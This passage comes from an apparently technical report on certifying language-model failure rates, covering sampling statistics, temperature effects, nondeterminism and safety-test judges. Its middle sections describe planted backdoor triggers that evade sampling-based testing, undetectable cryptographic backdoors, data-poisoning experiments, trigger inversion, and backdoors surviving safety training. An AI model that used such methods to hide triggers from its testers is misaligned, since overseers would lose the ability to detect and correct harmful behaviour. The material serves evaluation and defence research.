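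A separate mechanism explains the strings of wrong emoji that models often produced after a false "yes". Vogel examined a model's intermediate layers with a technique that shows the most likely tokens at each layer. *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) retells the finding: the late layers build a representation that amounts to "seahorse plus emoji", and the final layer converts it into the closest token in the vocabulary, which is a horse or a tropical fish because no seahorse emoji token exists. The missing token can't be the whole explanation, though Spicker concludes that the model's knowledge of the world is correct and only its vocabulary is at fault. A model needs no seahorse token to answer "no", so one that answers "yes" has made its mistake before it tries to produce the emoji.

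Most of the 2026 models with available results answer correctly. In Opper's *is there a seahorse emoji?*, a poll of six models from around March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Sonar Pro all answered no. Kimi K2.5 answered yes, citing a release date and a code point that belongs to the bison emoji. It answered no in another Opper poll, so its θ seems to lie between 0 and 1. GPT-5, released in 2025, answered yes in that second poll and in a third Opper poll, though only its answer in the third included an invented code point.

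These polls take one answer per model, which is very little evidence about θ. By the Clopper–Pearson formula, a single correct answer gives an upper bound of 95% on θ, at 95% confidence. GPT-5.4 could therefore have passed even if it usually gives the wrong answer. GPT-5's two wrong answers out of two show only that its θ is at least 22%, at the same confidence.

The tools available to a model also affect θ. In 2025, heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* found that Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly and that both had information about Vogel's post. A model that can look up the answer, or that was trained on articles debunking the myth, may have a θ near 0 even if an earlier version's was near 1.

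### What one bad prompt does to an average

Suppose D is a broad mix of everyday questions in which the seahorse question turns up once in ten million draws. A model that always gets it wrong then has a failure rate 0.00001 percentage points higher than an otherwise identical model that always gets it right. A test of 299 prompts has about a 0.003% chance of including the question. A tester would need about 30 million draws for a 95% chance of including it.

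A narrower D gives a more relevant average, but one prompt still hardly affects it. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on terms and entities that don't exist. The models gave false answers to 16.2% of questions about whether such a thing exists and 33.4% of questions about what it means. Someone about to ask whether an emoji exists learns from the first figure that such questions are fairly risky. But if a set of 10,000 existence questions has an average failure rate of 16.2%, changing one question from never failing to always failing would raise the average only to 16.21%.

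### Failure regions

Engineers dealt with the same problem in ordinary software long before language models. A conventional program is deterministic, which means that the same input always gives the same output. The inputs on which it gives a wrong output make up its failure region, F. The program always fails on an input in F and never fails on any other. We can still speak of its probability of failure, because we don't know which input will arrive next:

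R = P(X is in F), where X is a random input from D.

Suppose a payroll program miscalculates holiday pay for anyone hired on 29 February. If hiring dates are spread evenly across the calendar, the program fails for about one employee in 1,461. Despite this low average, an employee hired on that date will have the wrong holiday pay every month.

Safety-critical software needs very low failure rates, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examine whether anyone can show that a program achieves them. Their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, explains that the paper grew out of requirements for a failure probability below 10^−9 per hour. Under the zero-failure formula, showing this at 95% confidence takes about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, which is some 340,000 years for a single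 copy of the program or 340 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

Littlewood and Strigini also consider other evidence, including statistical models of how reliability improves as programmers fix faults, and arguments from good engineering practice. They conclude that combining these with testing helps, but not enough to show that a program meets the requirement. Their conclusion concerns only the average failure rate. A program that met the requirement could still have a failure region and fail every time on the inputs inside it.

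### Rare outputs in small language models

A language model at temperature 0 is also a deterministic program, so its failure rate over a distribution of inputs is the probability that an input falls in the failure region. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied regions too small for ordinary sampling to find. They used three small transformer language models, with one, two and four layers, and wrote eight rules for generating random inputs, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code.

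For each model and rule, the researchers ran about 4.3 billion random inputs (2^32) and recorded how often each token was the model's top choice. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5 and tested whether different methods could estimate those probabilities from only 65,536 runs (2^16) of the model. The formulas above show how hard this is for plain random sampling.

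| True probability of the token | Expected occurrences in 4.3 billion runs | Chance of at least one occurrence in 65,536 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−5 | 43,000 | 48% |
| 10^−7 | 430 | 0.65% |
| 10^−9 | 4.3 | 0.007% |

At the bottom of the range even the reference figures are rough, since they rest on about four occurrences.

Decoding is deterministic, so an input that produces the token once will produce it every time. As in model B, each of these tiny rates comes entirely from inputs that always "fail".

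Wu and Hilton tested two ways to improve on plain sampling. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the model produces the rare target token more often, and corrects for the change. If the new distribution makes a certain input 1,000 times as likely, each occurrence counts as one thousandth. Activation extrapolation works even if the target token never appears in the samples. It fits a statistical distribution to the numbers inside the model on ordinary inputs, then calculates how often those numbers would be extreme enough to produce the token.

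To score an estimate q of a true probability p, they used the formula

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high, so false reassurance is penalized more heavily. Both importance sampling methods scored better than both extrapolation methods, and the simpler extrapolation method was barely better than guessing the same constant for every token.

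Wu and Hilton acknowledge that their rules choose each input token independently, so the inputs don't resemble real prompts, and that their target behaviours are single tokens, which a developer could simply filter out. These methods also produce estimates without a confidence level, which matters for certificates. If importance sampling doesn't find any inputs that produce the rare output, it estimates a probability of zero.

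### A trigger that sampling misses

Unlike the failures discussed so far, a backdoor is deliberate. It is a hidden rule that someone plants in a model so that the model misbehaves on certain inputs, called triggers, and works normally on all others. The arithmetic of failure regions applies directly to backdoors.

Let two models behave identically except on a set of prompts T, which has total probability ε under D. The clean model never fails on T and the backdoored model always does. If a tester draws n prompts independently, the chance that all of them miss T is (1 − ε)^n, so the chance that at least one lands in T is

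1 − (1 − ε)^n.

If a random prompt lands in T with probability ε = 10^−9, a sample of n = 1,000,000 prompts has a 0.1% chance of including one from T. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3/ε draws, or 3 billion.

When every draw misses T, the test can't distinguish the models. If the tester runs both models on the same prompts with the same random numbers for decoding, their answers are identical outside T, so any method of analysis gives the same result for both. The chance of raising an alarm can therefore differ between them by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^n. A test that wrongly flags 5% of clean models will flag at most 5.1% of models with this backdoor.

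This result is stronger than the one for models A and B because running each prompt repeatedly doesn't help here. Reading every answer or hiring a better judge doesn't help either, since prompts outside T give no information about how the model behaves on prompts in T.

The certificate would still be correct for both models. A million draws without a failure give an upper bound of about 3 in a million at 95% confidence, and the backdoored model's true failure rate of 1 in a billion is below that bound. A realistic ε could be much smaller than 10^−9, since the random prefixes in LLMCert-B give any particular string of 100 tokens a probability of around 10^−500.

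### A drawn prompt and a chosen one

Suppose three people use the backdoored model. The first sends a prompt drawn at random from D and has a one-in-a-billion chance of a failure. The second knows a trigger, sends it, and gets a failure every time. The third writes prompts that follow a different distribution, Q, and gets failures at a rate of Q(T), the probability that a prompt from Q is in the trigger set T. We can't infer Q(T) from D unless we know how the two distributions are related.

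Even with the earlier bound of c · R for a changed distribution, the certificate gives no useful limit on the failure rate for someone who sends only triggers. For that person, c (the largest factor by which any prompt becomes more likely) is at least 1/ε, or a billion. With R = ε, the bound is at least 1, and every failure rate satisfies it.

A small amount of chosen traffic is enough to break the certified bound. Let a share a of all requests come from people who send the trigger, while the rest come from D. The overall failure rate is

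a + (1 − a) · ε.

If one request in 10,000 carries the trigger, the model fails on about 0.01% of requests, which is 33 times the certified limit of 3 in a million. The failure rate exceeds the limit once the trigger appears in more than about three requests per million. The model and its failure rate on D haven't changed since the test, so the certificate remains true, but the prompts the model now receives no longer come from D.

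The seahorse question went through this shift without any attacker. Few people would have had a reason to ask it before September 2025, when it became a joke on social media. Large numbers of people then typed it in, many because they had heard the model would get it wrong. A certificate based on the previous year's questions would have been a poor guide to the answers they got.

Someone who doesn't know the trigger would need a billion attempts on average to find it by drawing prompts from D. A search that uses the model's answers as clues might need far fewer, and cryptographers have studied whether a backdoor can prevent this.

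### Triggers that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on applications the company hasn't seen and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it change small details of any application so that the classifier approves it. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that random spot-checks will miss wrong behaviour on inputs that are rare in the test distribution.

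Their first theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning codes that let anyone check who wrote a message but that only the holder of a key can produce. Any classifier then has a backdoored counterpart, and no efficient algorithm without the key can use queries to find even one input on which the two differ. An algorithm is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The tester may choose each query based on earlier answers, so the theorem covers far more than random sampling from D. Even someone who has seen many working triggers can't make a new one without the key.

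Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for two simple types of model with randomly generated internal features, no efficient algorithm can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, even with all the weights and training data. One result assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The other, for networks with a single hidden layer, assumes that it is hard to detect a faint hidden pattern in noisy data.

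These theorems also limit what a robustness certificate can establish. Suppose a training method produces classifiers that small changes to the input can never fool. If the method has an undetectable backdoor, no efficient test can distinguish such a classifier from another one that someone with the key can fool on every input.

The theorems about querying apply to any classifier, but those about inspection don't extend to modern language models. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their approach works for other popular training methods. They also show that adding random noise to each input can disable even an undetected backdoor, provided the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. A few more rounds of training may not remove it.

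### Triggers in trained language models

Most research on backdoors in language models concerns an attacker who corrupts part of the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such an attacker can't get cryptographic protection if the secret rule enters training only through the labels on the corrupted examples. The proof assumes that the defender can see the weights and has as many labelled examples, both triggers and ordinary inputs, as the attacker used.

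If training on labelled examples makes a model respond to triggers and ignore other inputs, the training procedure has learned the attacker's rule from those examples. A defender with equally many examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. If no efficient procedure can learn the rule, the attacker's training will fail too.

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of secret rule for lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one number in the list, the attacker's models separated new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule depended on all 16 numbers, both accuracies were about 50%, the same as guessing. The attacker's models had partly memorised their training examples, with 82% to 87% accuracy, but this didn't carry over to new ones.

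Kaneko also reproduced three published backdoors, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's and defender's accuracies were again close, at 86% and 84% for sentence structure, 79% and 80% for style, and 90% and 88% for word patterns.

These backdoors were much less precise than the ideal one in the ε argument. They responded to 76–89% of new triggers and 9–18% of inputs that weren't triggers. If the 9% held for ordinary prompts from D, the chance of a clean run of 299 would be less than one in a trillion. A small certificate test would therefore expose backdoors like these, but it would miss precise ones.

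Retraining may not remove a trigger that sampling has missed. Kaneko cites work by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) and Kong and colleagues (2025) in which backdoors in language models survived later safety training.

The defender's main difficulty is getting examples of triggers, as Kaneko acknowledges. In the experiment with lists of numbers, half of all possible inputs were triggers. But if ε is 10^−9, a defender who waits for triggers to appear in ordinary traffic needs about 10 trillion prompts to collect 10,000 of them. In practice, the examples come from the model's own testers deliberately attacking it, or from investigations after something has gone wrong.

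### Looking inside the model

The ε argument assumes that the tester only runs the model on sampled prompts. But a tester with access to the weights can look for the trigger directly. This method, called trigger inversion, works backwards from a bad output to inputs that would make it likely.

Kaneko's experiments give this reply some support. In one, the defender started with no examples, used an existing inversion method, Piccolo, to propose likely triggers, and ran the backdoored model on them to see which worked. The actual triggers required between one and ten particular strings to appear together. With one or two strings, the defender could reconstruct the rule from as few examples as with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many. Within the limit of 10,000 examples, some attempts failed at nine strings and most failed at ten.

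That is far better than waiting for a one-in-a-billion event, but the defender already knew the exact sentence that Piccolo was trying to make the model produce. Someone testing a model for harmful behaviour in general has no single sentence to search for, only a judge that can recognise many kinds of bad answer. The experiment therefore shows that inversion can find fairly simple triggers for a known response, but not how well it would work when the response is unknown.

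In theory, an analyst who understands how a model works might also be able to estimate the probability of a bad output without finding a prompt that causes it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Finding an input that gives a particular string is infeasible, but estimating the probability of that string is easy, because the function's outputs behave like random ones. The experimental evidence is weak so far. Extrapolating from internal activations beat plain sampling but did worse than searching for inputs, and the models tested had at most four layers.

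Other results suggest that inspection can't always succeed. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for their two simple types of model. Christiano and colleagues (2025), whose work Kaneko discusses, study an attacker who can choose the backdoored function directly instead of working through training data. They show that a defender can efficiently recognise triggers if the attacker's functions come from a class that is easy to learn. But if it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful, a defender can't always recognise triggers efficiently in general programs of moderate size. Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights. A defender can see every weight and still may not be able to recover the rule. Whether inspection works depends heavily on how the trigger got into the model, which a buyer of the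 finished model may have no way of knowing.

Even a perfect estimate from inside the model would usually be an estimate of R, which guarantees that no prompt fails only if it is extremely small. At temperature 0, a prompt that fails adds its whole probability under D to the failure rate, so no prompt can fail if R is lower than the probability of the least likely prompt in D. For a list of N equally likely prompts, R must be below 1/N. Showing this at 95% confidence by random sampling takes about 3N draws without a failure, so running each prompt once would be quicker and more certain. For the strings of 100 random tokens in LLMCert-B, R would have to be below about 10^−500, which no amount of sampling could show. A mathematical analysis of the weights might show it in principle, but the methods that Wu and Hilton tested give estimates, and an estimate of zero does not prove that no prompt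 fails.

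## One request asked many times: how random decoding changes the risk

A planted trigger makes a model fail every time, but many other prompts get a bad answer only some of the time. The model computes a score for every possible next token, and random decoding turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If token v has score z_v, the chance of drawing it is

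exp(z_v / T) / Σ exp(z_u / T),

where the sum covers every token u in the vocabulary. At T = 1 the model uses its own probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest tokens more, and at T = 0 the model simply takes the top one.

### Lower temperature, different risk

Suppose the first token decides whether a model refuses a harmful request, and at temperature 1 the model complies 10% of the time. Halving the temperature squares the odds of refusing, from 9:1 to 81:1, so θ(x) falls to 1.2%. At temperature 0, it falls to zero. But if the model complies 60% of the time at temperature 1, the same changes raise θ(x) to 69% and then to 100%. A lower temperature therefore makes the model more predictable on each prompt, but not necessarily safer.

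Changing the temperature can also change the average failure rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, imagines a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly at temperature 1 is spread evenly across questions between one third and 1. The model's average failure rate is then one third. At temperature 0 it always fails on a quarter of the questions and never on the rest, so the rate falls to a quarter. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores.

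The risk on individual prompts may change even when the average does not. Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, gave 240 arithmetic problems to three models, once at temperature 0 and four times at each of three higher temperatures. Mixtral-8x7B's accuracy stayed between 30.1% and 30.4% at all four temperatures, which Grover takes as a sign of stability. But if Mixtral had an independent 30% chance of getting each problem right, its accuracy over 240 problems would still typically move by only about 3 percentage points from run to run, even though it would get different problems right each time.

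Wang looked at the two sources of variance separately on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. In comparisons between pairs of models, most of the variance came from differences between questions at temperature 0.2 and from random decoding at 0.8, while the total variance stayed about the same. Raising the temperature made the models less like model B and more like model A, and a test with one answer per question would have missed the change.

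### Why temperature zero still varies

The same prompt often gets different answers even at temperature 0, where tokens aren't sampled at random. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of this variation to the way servers group requests. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. That order can change the total because computers round as they add. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes to 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes to 0.1. When two tokens have almost equal scores, the rounding can determine which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

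Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The lab then rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The rewritten calculations were slower, and in a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

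LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names batch size as the largest cause and describes building the fix into SGLang, a program for running language models on servers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of graphics processors matter as well, especially for reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can change the whole chain of thought.

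Different wording affects the failure rate only if it changes the judge's verdict. Feynman was born in Queens, which is part of New York City, so a judge checking the birthplace would pass all 1,000 answers. At temperature 0, θ(x) will be very close to 0 or 1 for most prompts. The exceptions are prompts where a good and a bad answer are nearly tied.

This variation also depends on how busy the server is, so it isn't a fresh random draw each time. A tester who sends 100 copies of a prompt at a quiet hour might get 100 identical good answers, while users at a busy hour get some bad ones.

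### Twenty answers to each harmful request

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got more than one label across the 20 answers. The share was smaller across the five answers at a single temperature.

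| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

The table gives the share of requests whose five answers did not all get the same label. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B produced five identical texts for 17.6% of requests, but the label changed for only 9.2%, so when the wording varied, the label usually stayed the same.

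Larsen treats the most common label among the 20 answers as correct. By that standard, a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B would misclassify about 7.5% of requests (the paper's discussion gives 7.6%). When the temperature was fixed and the reference came from five answers, the misclassification rate was 1.3% at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1.

These figures probably overstate how reliable a single answer is, because that answer also counts toward the majority. If two labels are equally likely, one answer matches the majority of five 69% of the time, even though it gives no information about which label is more common. The majority is also an odd standard for safety. A model that complies with a request 9 times in 20 and refuses the other 11 counts as refusing it, and a test that samples one refusal counts as correct, even though θ(x) is around 45%.

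The share of unstable requests varied by topic. Of the 112 requests about copyright, 89% had less than 80% agreement among their answers, compared with 22% of the 118 about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen sorted requests into topics by keyword, so the boundaries are rough, but the differences are large. It also makes sense that a model's answers vary most where it is least clear that a request is harmful.

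The measured compliance rate depended considerably on the judge. Larsen used two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. For two of the models, both judges labelled every answer, and they agreed on 89.1% of about 35,000 answers. But Claude labelled 8.3% of the answers as compliance, while Llama labelled 5.6%. Of the answers that Claude labelled as compliance, Llama labelled nearly a third as refusals. Without human labels, we can't tell which judge was more accurate, and both could make the same mistakes.

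Claude also ran at its default temperature of 1, so its verdicts were themselves partly random. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers at temperature 0 to 154 requests, and Claude still gave mixed labels for 9 of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, Claude did this for only 1 request in 643. When a judge labels identical answers differently, the measured θ(x) includes the judge's randomness as well as the model's.

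### A hundred answers per prompt

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) used fewer prompts but sampled each one more times. Four models answered 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH, a safety benchmark, first 3 times each and then 100 times each at temperature 0. They also answered each prompt 50 times at temperature 0.5 and 20 times at temperature 0.8. Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 with 3 answers per prompt, but its failure rate with 100 answers was 19.5%. GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 with 3 answers, and its failure rate with 100 was 7.8%.

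Broadwater concludes that short tests hide differences in reliability, but the number of answers can't explain this gap. Averaging 3 answers per prompt gives the same expected score as averaging 100, only with less precision. The paper's scoring rule gives 1 for a safe answer, 0.5 for one that fails to refuse clearly, and 0 for anything worse. Under this rule, Gemma's 100 answers per prompt imply a score of 0.876. The difference from 0.978 is about six standard errors for a test with 270 answers, which is far too large for random decoding to explain. Something else must have differed between the two measurements, most likely the scoring.

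The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had instructions to count any response to a harmful request as a failure unless it contained an explicit refusal, so a harmless answer that changed the subject would fail. Of Gemma's 19.5% failure rate, 14.1 percentage points were missing refusals and 5.4 were harmful content. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were "gibberish", a category that includes incomplete sentences, so an answer cut short by a length limit could count as gibberish. Gemma's failure rate was 2.5 times that of GPT-OSS when everything counted, 4.2 times when only harmful content counted, and 11.4 times when missing refusals counted but gibberish did not. Broadwater checked 100 verdicts by hand and recommends a closer audit of how the judge distinguishes safe answers from missing refusals, since the failure rates depend heavily on that distinction.

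Raising GPT-OSS's temperature from 0 to 0.8 lowered its failure rate from about 8% to about 3%.

A companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), covers the same method and models. It reports more prompts, about 225, but identical results for the preliminary tests, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. It states that short tests systematically underestimate the frequency of failures. This is true of the share of prompts with at least one failure, which can only grow as answers accumulate, but not of the failure rate.

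### Telling model A from model B

If a tester draws n prompts from D, takes m answers to each and averages all the results, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

Var(θ)/n + E[θ(1 − θ)]/(nm).

The first term comes from the choice of prompts and the second from random decoding. More answers per prompt reduce only the second term, while more prompts reduce both. Miller derives this split for test scores in general and gives an example where θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In that example, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

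The variation in model A's failures (a 1% risk on every prompt) comes entirely from random decoding, while the variation in model B's (certain failure on 1% of prompts) comes entirely from which prompts are sampled. With one answer to each of 1,000 prompts, the estimate of R has a standard error of 0.31 percentage points for both models. Collecting another 99,000 answers, for a total of 100 per prompt, reduces the standard error to 0.03 points for model A but leaves it at 0.31 for model B.

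Repeated answers to the same prompt are useful for telling the two models apart, though two per prompt are enough. Model A fails twice on the same prompt with probability 0.01 × 0.01, so among 1,000 prompts we expect 0.1 double failures, compared with 10 for model B. A tester who guesses "model B" whenever at least two prompts fail twice will be wrong about 0.5% of the time if the model is A and 0.05% of the time if it is B.

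The difference grows with more answers. The table shows the share of prompts that fail at least once.

| Answers per prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |

We can make the same comparison with the results in Broadwater's companion paper, where the models failed on 14.4% of answers in the test that collected three answers per prompt. If every combination of model and prompt had that same chance of failure, about 63% of combinations would have had three clean answers. If each combination either always failed or never did, 85.6% would have. The actual figure was 81.7%, much closer to the 85.6% expected under model B, as we would expect at temperature 0.

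### Why 10 prompts with 100 answers are not 1,000 trials

The Clopper–Pearson formula assumes independent trials. Repeated answers to one prompt are not independent draws from D because they share the same θ(x), so treating them as independent can badly overstate the evidence. If a tester takes 100 answers to each of 10 prompts and all are clean, the formula with n = 1,000 gives a 95% upper bound of 0.3% on R. Model B has a failure rate of 1%, but it produces this result whenever none of the 10 prompts is in its bad set, so the supposed 95% bound is wrong in at least 90% of such tests. Ten clean prompts support an upper bound of only 26%.

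For estimating R, the n × m answers are worth about

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts. For 10 prompts with 100 answers each, that is 1,000 for model A, where ρ = 0, and 10 for model B, where ρ = 1. At ρ = 0.5 it is about 20, so even a moderate difference between prompts removes most of the benefit.

Benchmarks have the same problem when several questions share a passage. Miller's example is DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

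A certificate can validly use repeated answers by recording one result per prompt, namely whether it failed at least once in m answers. These results are independent, so the usual formula applies. If 299 prompts each get 100 clean answers, then with 95% confidence the chance that a random prompt fails at least once in 100 answers is at most 1%. The bound on R is still 1%, because model B is as likely to pass this test as the one with single answers.

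But we learn much more about how the failures are spread across prompts. A prompt with θ(x) of 5% or more has at least a 99.4% chance of failing at least once in 100 answers. So at most about 1% of prompts can be that risky, compared with 20% when we had one clean answer per prompt. Repeating each prompt rules out a model that fails occasionally on many prompts, but not one that fails often on a few.

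### What m answers reveal about the spread

With m answers per prompt, the tester knows how many prompts failed no times, once, twice and so on up to m. The chance that a random prompt fails exactly k times is

C(m, k) · E[θ^k (1 − θ)^(m − k)].

Multiplying out the brackets leaves only the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θ^m, which are called the first m moments. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) use this in *Learning Populations of Parameters* to show that the counts contain no information about higher moments, however many prompts there are. One answer per prompt is enough to estimate the average of θ, which is R. With two answers, the share of prompts that fail both times also estimates the average of θ², so we can estimate the variance of θ.

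Two models can have the same failure rate and the same chance of failing twice in two answers to a random prompt, even though only one of them has prompts on which it always fails. Suppose model C fails half the time on 2% of prompts, while model D fails every time on a third of 1% of prompts and a quarter of the time on another 2.67%. Neither fails on any other prompt. Both have a failure rate of 1% and a 0.5% chance of failing twice, so no test with two answers per prompt can distinguish them. A third answer begins to separate them, since the chance of failing all three times is 0.25% for C and 0.375% for D.

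Tian and colleagues also prove a limit on how accurately any method can estimate the spread of θ. They measure the error by sorting the estimated and true values of θ and taking the average gap between them. For any method, there is some spread for which the expected error is more than 1/(4m), even with unlimited prompts. With 100 answers per prompt, that is 0.25 percentage points, or a quarter of R when R is 1%. Their method's error is within a constant factor of this limit, but the guarantee requires a number of prompts that grows exponentially with m. Even a perfect estimate would show only how many prompts have each level of risk, without identifying them.

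### When more attempts reverse a ranking

Differences in how failures are spread across prompts can make one system look safer than another on a single attempt but riskier over several. For example, a version of model B that always fails on 2% of prompts has twice model A's failure rate on one attempt. But with three attempts per prompt, model A fails at least once on 2.97% of prompts, while this version of model B still fails on 2%.

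*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports such a reversal in practice. The study compared different sources of adversarial prompts on 159 harmful requests. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one source had a lower success rate than another with a single attempt per request, but a higher one with 15 attempts.

To predict how the risk grows, they assume that θ follows a Beta distribution across requests. This is a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, with density proportional to

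θ^(α − 1) · (1 − θ)^(β − 1).

The numbers α and β set the shape of the distribution, and the average θ is α/(α + β). When α is below 1, many requests have a θ close to zero, and the share of requests with no failure in N attempts is roughly proportional to N^(−α). If α is 0.4, ten times as many attempts reduce that share by a factor of about 2.5.

Feng and colleagues fitted the curve to 100 attempts per request and predicted the share of requests with at least one failure in 1,000 attempts. Over 12 combinations of prompt source, model and judge, the average error was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed failure frequency as its true θ, had an average error of 12.04 points, mainly because it assumes that a request with no failures in 100 attempts will never fail. In one case the simpler method predicted 77%, the Beta method predicted 89%, and the true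 figure was 93%.

Their θ is broader than θ(x), because each attempt involves a new wording of the request, a new answer and a new verdict. In this report's terms, it is the failure rate over a small distribution of prompts built around one request. Feng and colleagues point out that the fitted values are specific to one dataset. The Beta distribution also assigns zero probability to a θ of exactly zero, so the model implies that every request eventually fails. The predictions were fairly accurate at 1,000 attempts, but that is weak evidence that they would be accurate at a billion.

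The judge's false alarms also build up over many attempts. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 1,000 safe answers. The two judges in these experiments sometimes differed by almost ten points on the same prompt source and model, with one giving 97.6% at 1,000 attempts and the other 88.0%.

### How much one answer tells us about θ(x)

A tester's conclusion from one bad answer should depend on how θ varies across prompts. After a bad answer, the prompt's θ(x) is still 1% under model A but must be 100% under model B. Wang finds that a Beta distribution with α equal to the average score and β equal to 1 minus that average fits many correctness benchmarks well. If failure rates averaging 1% followed the same pattern, one bad answer would raise the expected θ(x) from 1% to about 50%, and one clean answer would lower it to 0.5%. This pattern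 also implies a ρ of 0.5, the case in which 1,000 answers to 10 prompts were worth about 20.

So a bad answer is a good reason to test a prompt again, but it doesn't show that θ(x) is large. In Larsen's data, 454 of about 3,500 combinations of model and request produced at least one compliant answer in 20. Larsen puts the median expected number of attempts before compliance at 2 for these 454, but selecting combinations this way makes rare failures look common. A request with a θ(x) of 1% has an 18% chance of at least one failure in 20 answers, and when that happens its observed failure rate is at least 5%.

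A clean answer doesn't show that θ(x) is zero either. The other 87% of combinations had no compliant answers among their 20, but 20 clean answers from a single prompt at a fixed temperature are consistent with a θ(x) of up to 14% at 95% confidence.

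## From a small test to a large deployment

If a certificate limits the failure rate to 1%, we can still expect up to 10,000 failures in a million prompts from D. We can't tell from the bound whether these failures are scattered, as with model A, or fall on the same requests every time, as with model B. The developer would need to respond differently in each case.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study the spread of θ(x) as well as its average. They measure θ(x), which they call the elicitation probability, on a few hundred prompts. They then use the highest values to forecast how high θ(x) will get among tens of thousands of prompts. Most of the team works at Anthropic, and the models they tested are Anthropic's.

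### Three measures of risk

The paper defines three quantities for a deployment of n prompts x₁, …, xₙ. The worst-query risk is the highest θ among them, max θ(xᵢ). The behaviour frequency is the share of prompts in D whose θ is above a threshold τ, or P(θ(X) > τ). The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each prompt once:

1 − (1 − θ(x₁)) · (1 − θ(x₂)) · … · (1 − θ(xₙ)).

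Suppose a deployment has 10,000 different prompts whose θ values add up to 1. The average failure rate is then 0.01%, and the expected number of failures is 1. The three measures still depend on how the risk is spread across the prompts.

| θ on the 10,000 prompts | Worst-query risk | Share with θ above 0.5 | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 on every prompt | 0.0001 | 0 | 63% |
| 0.25 on four prompts, 0 on the rest | 0.25 | 0 | 68% |
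| 1 on one prompt, 0 on the rest | 1 | 0.01% | 100% |

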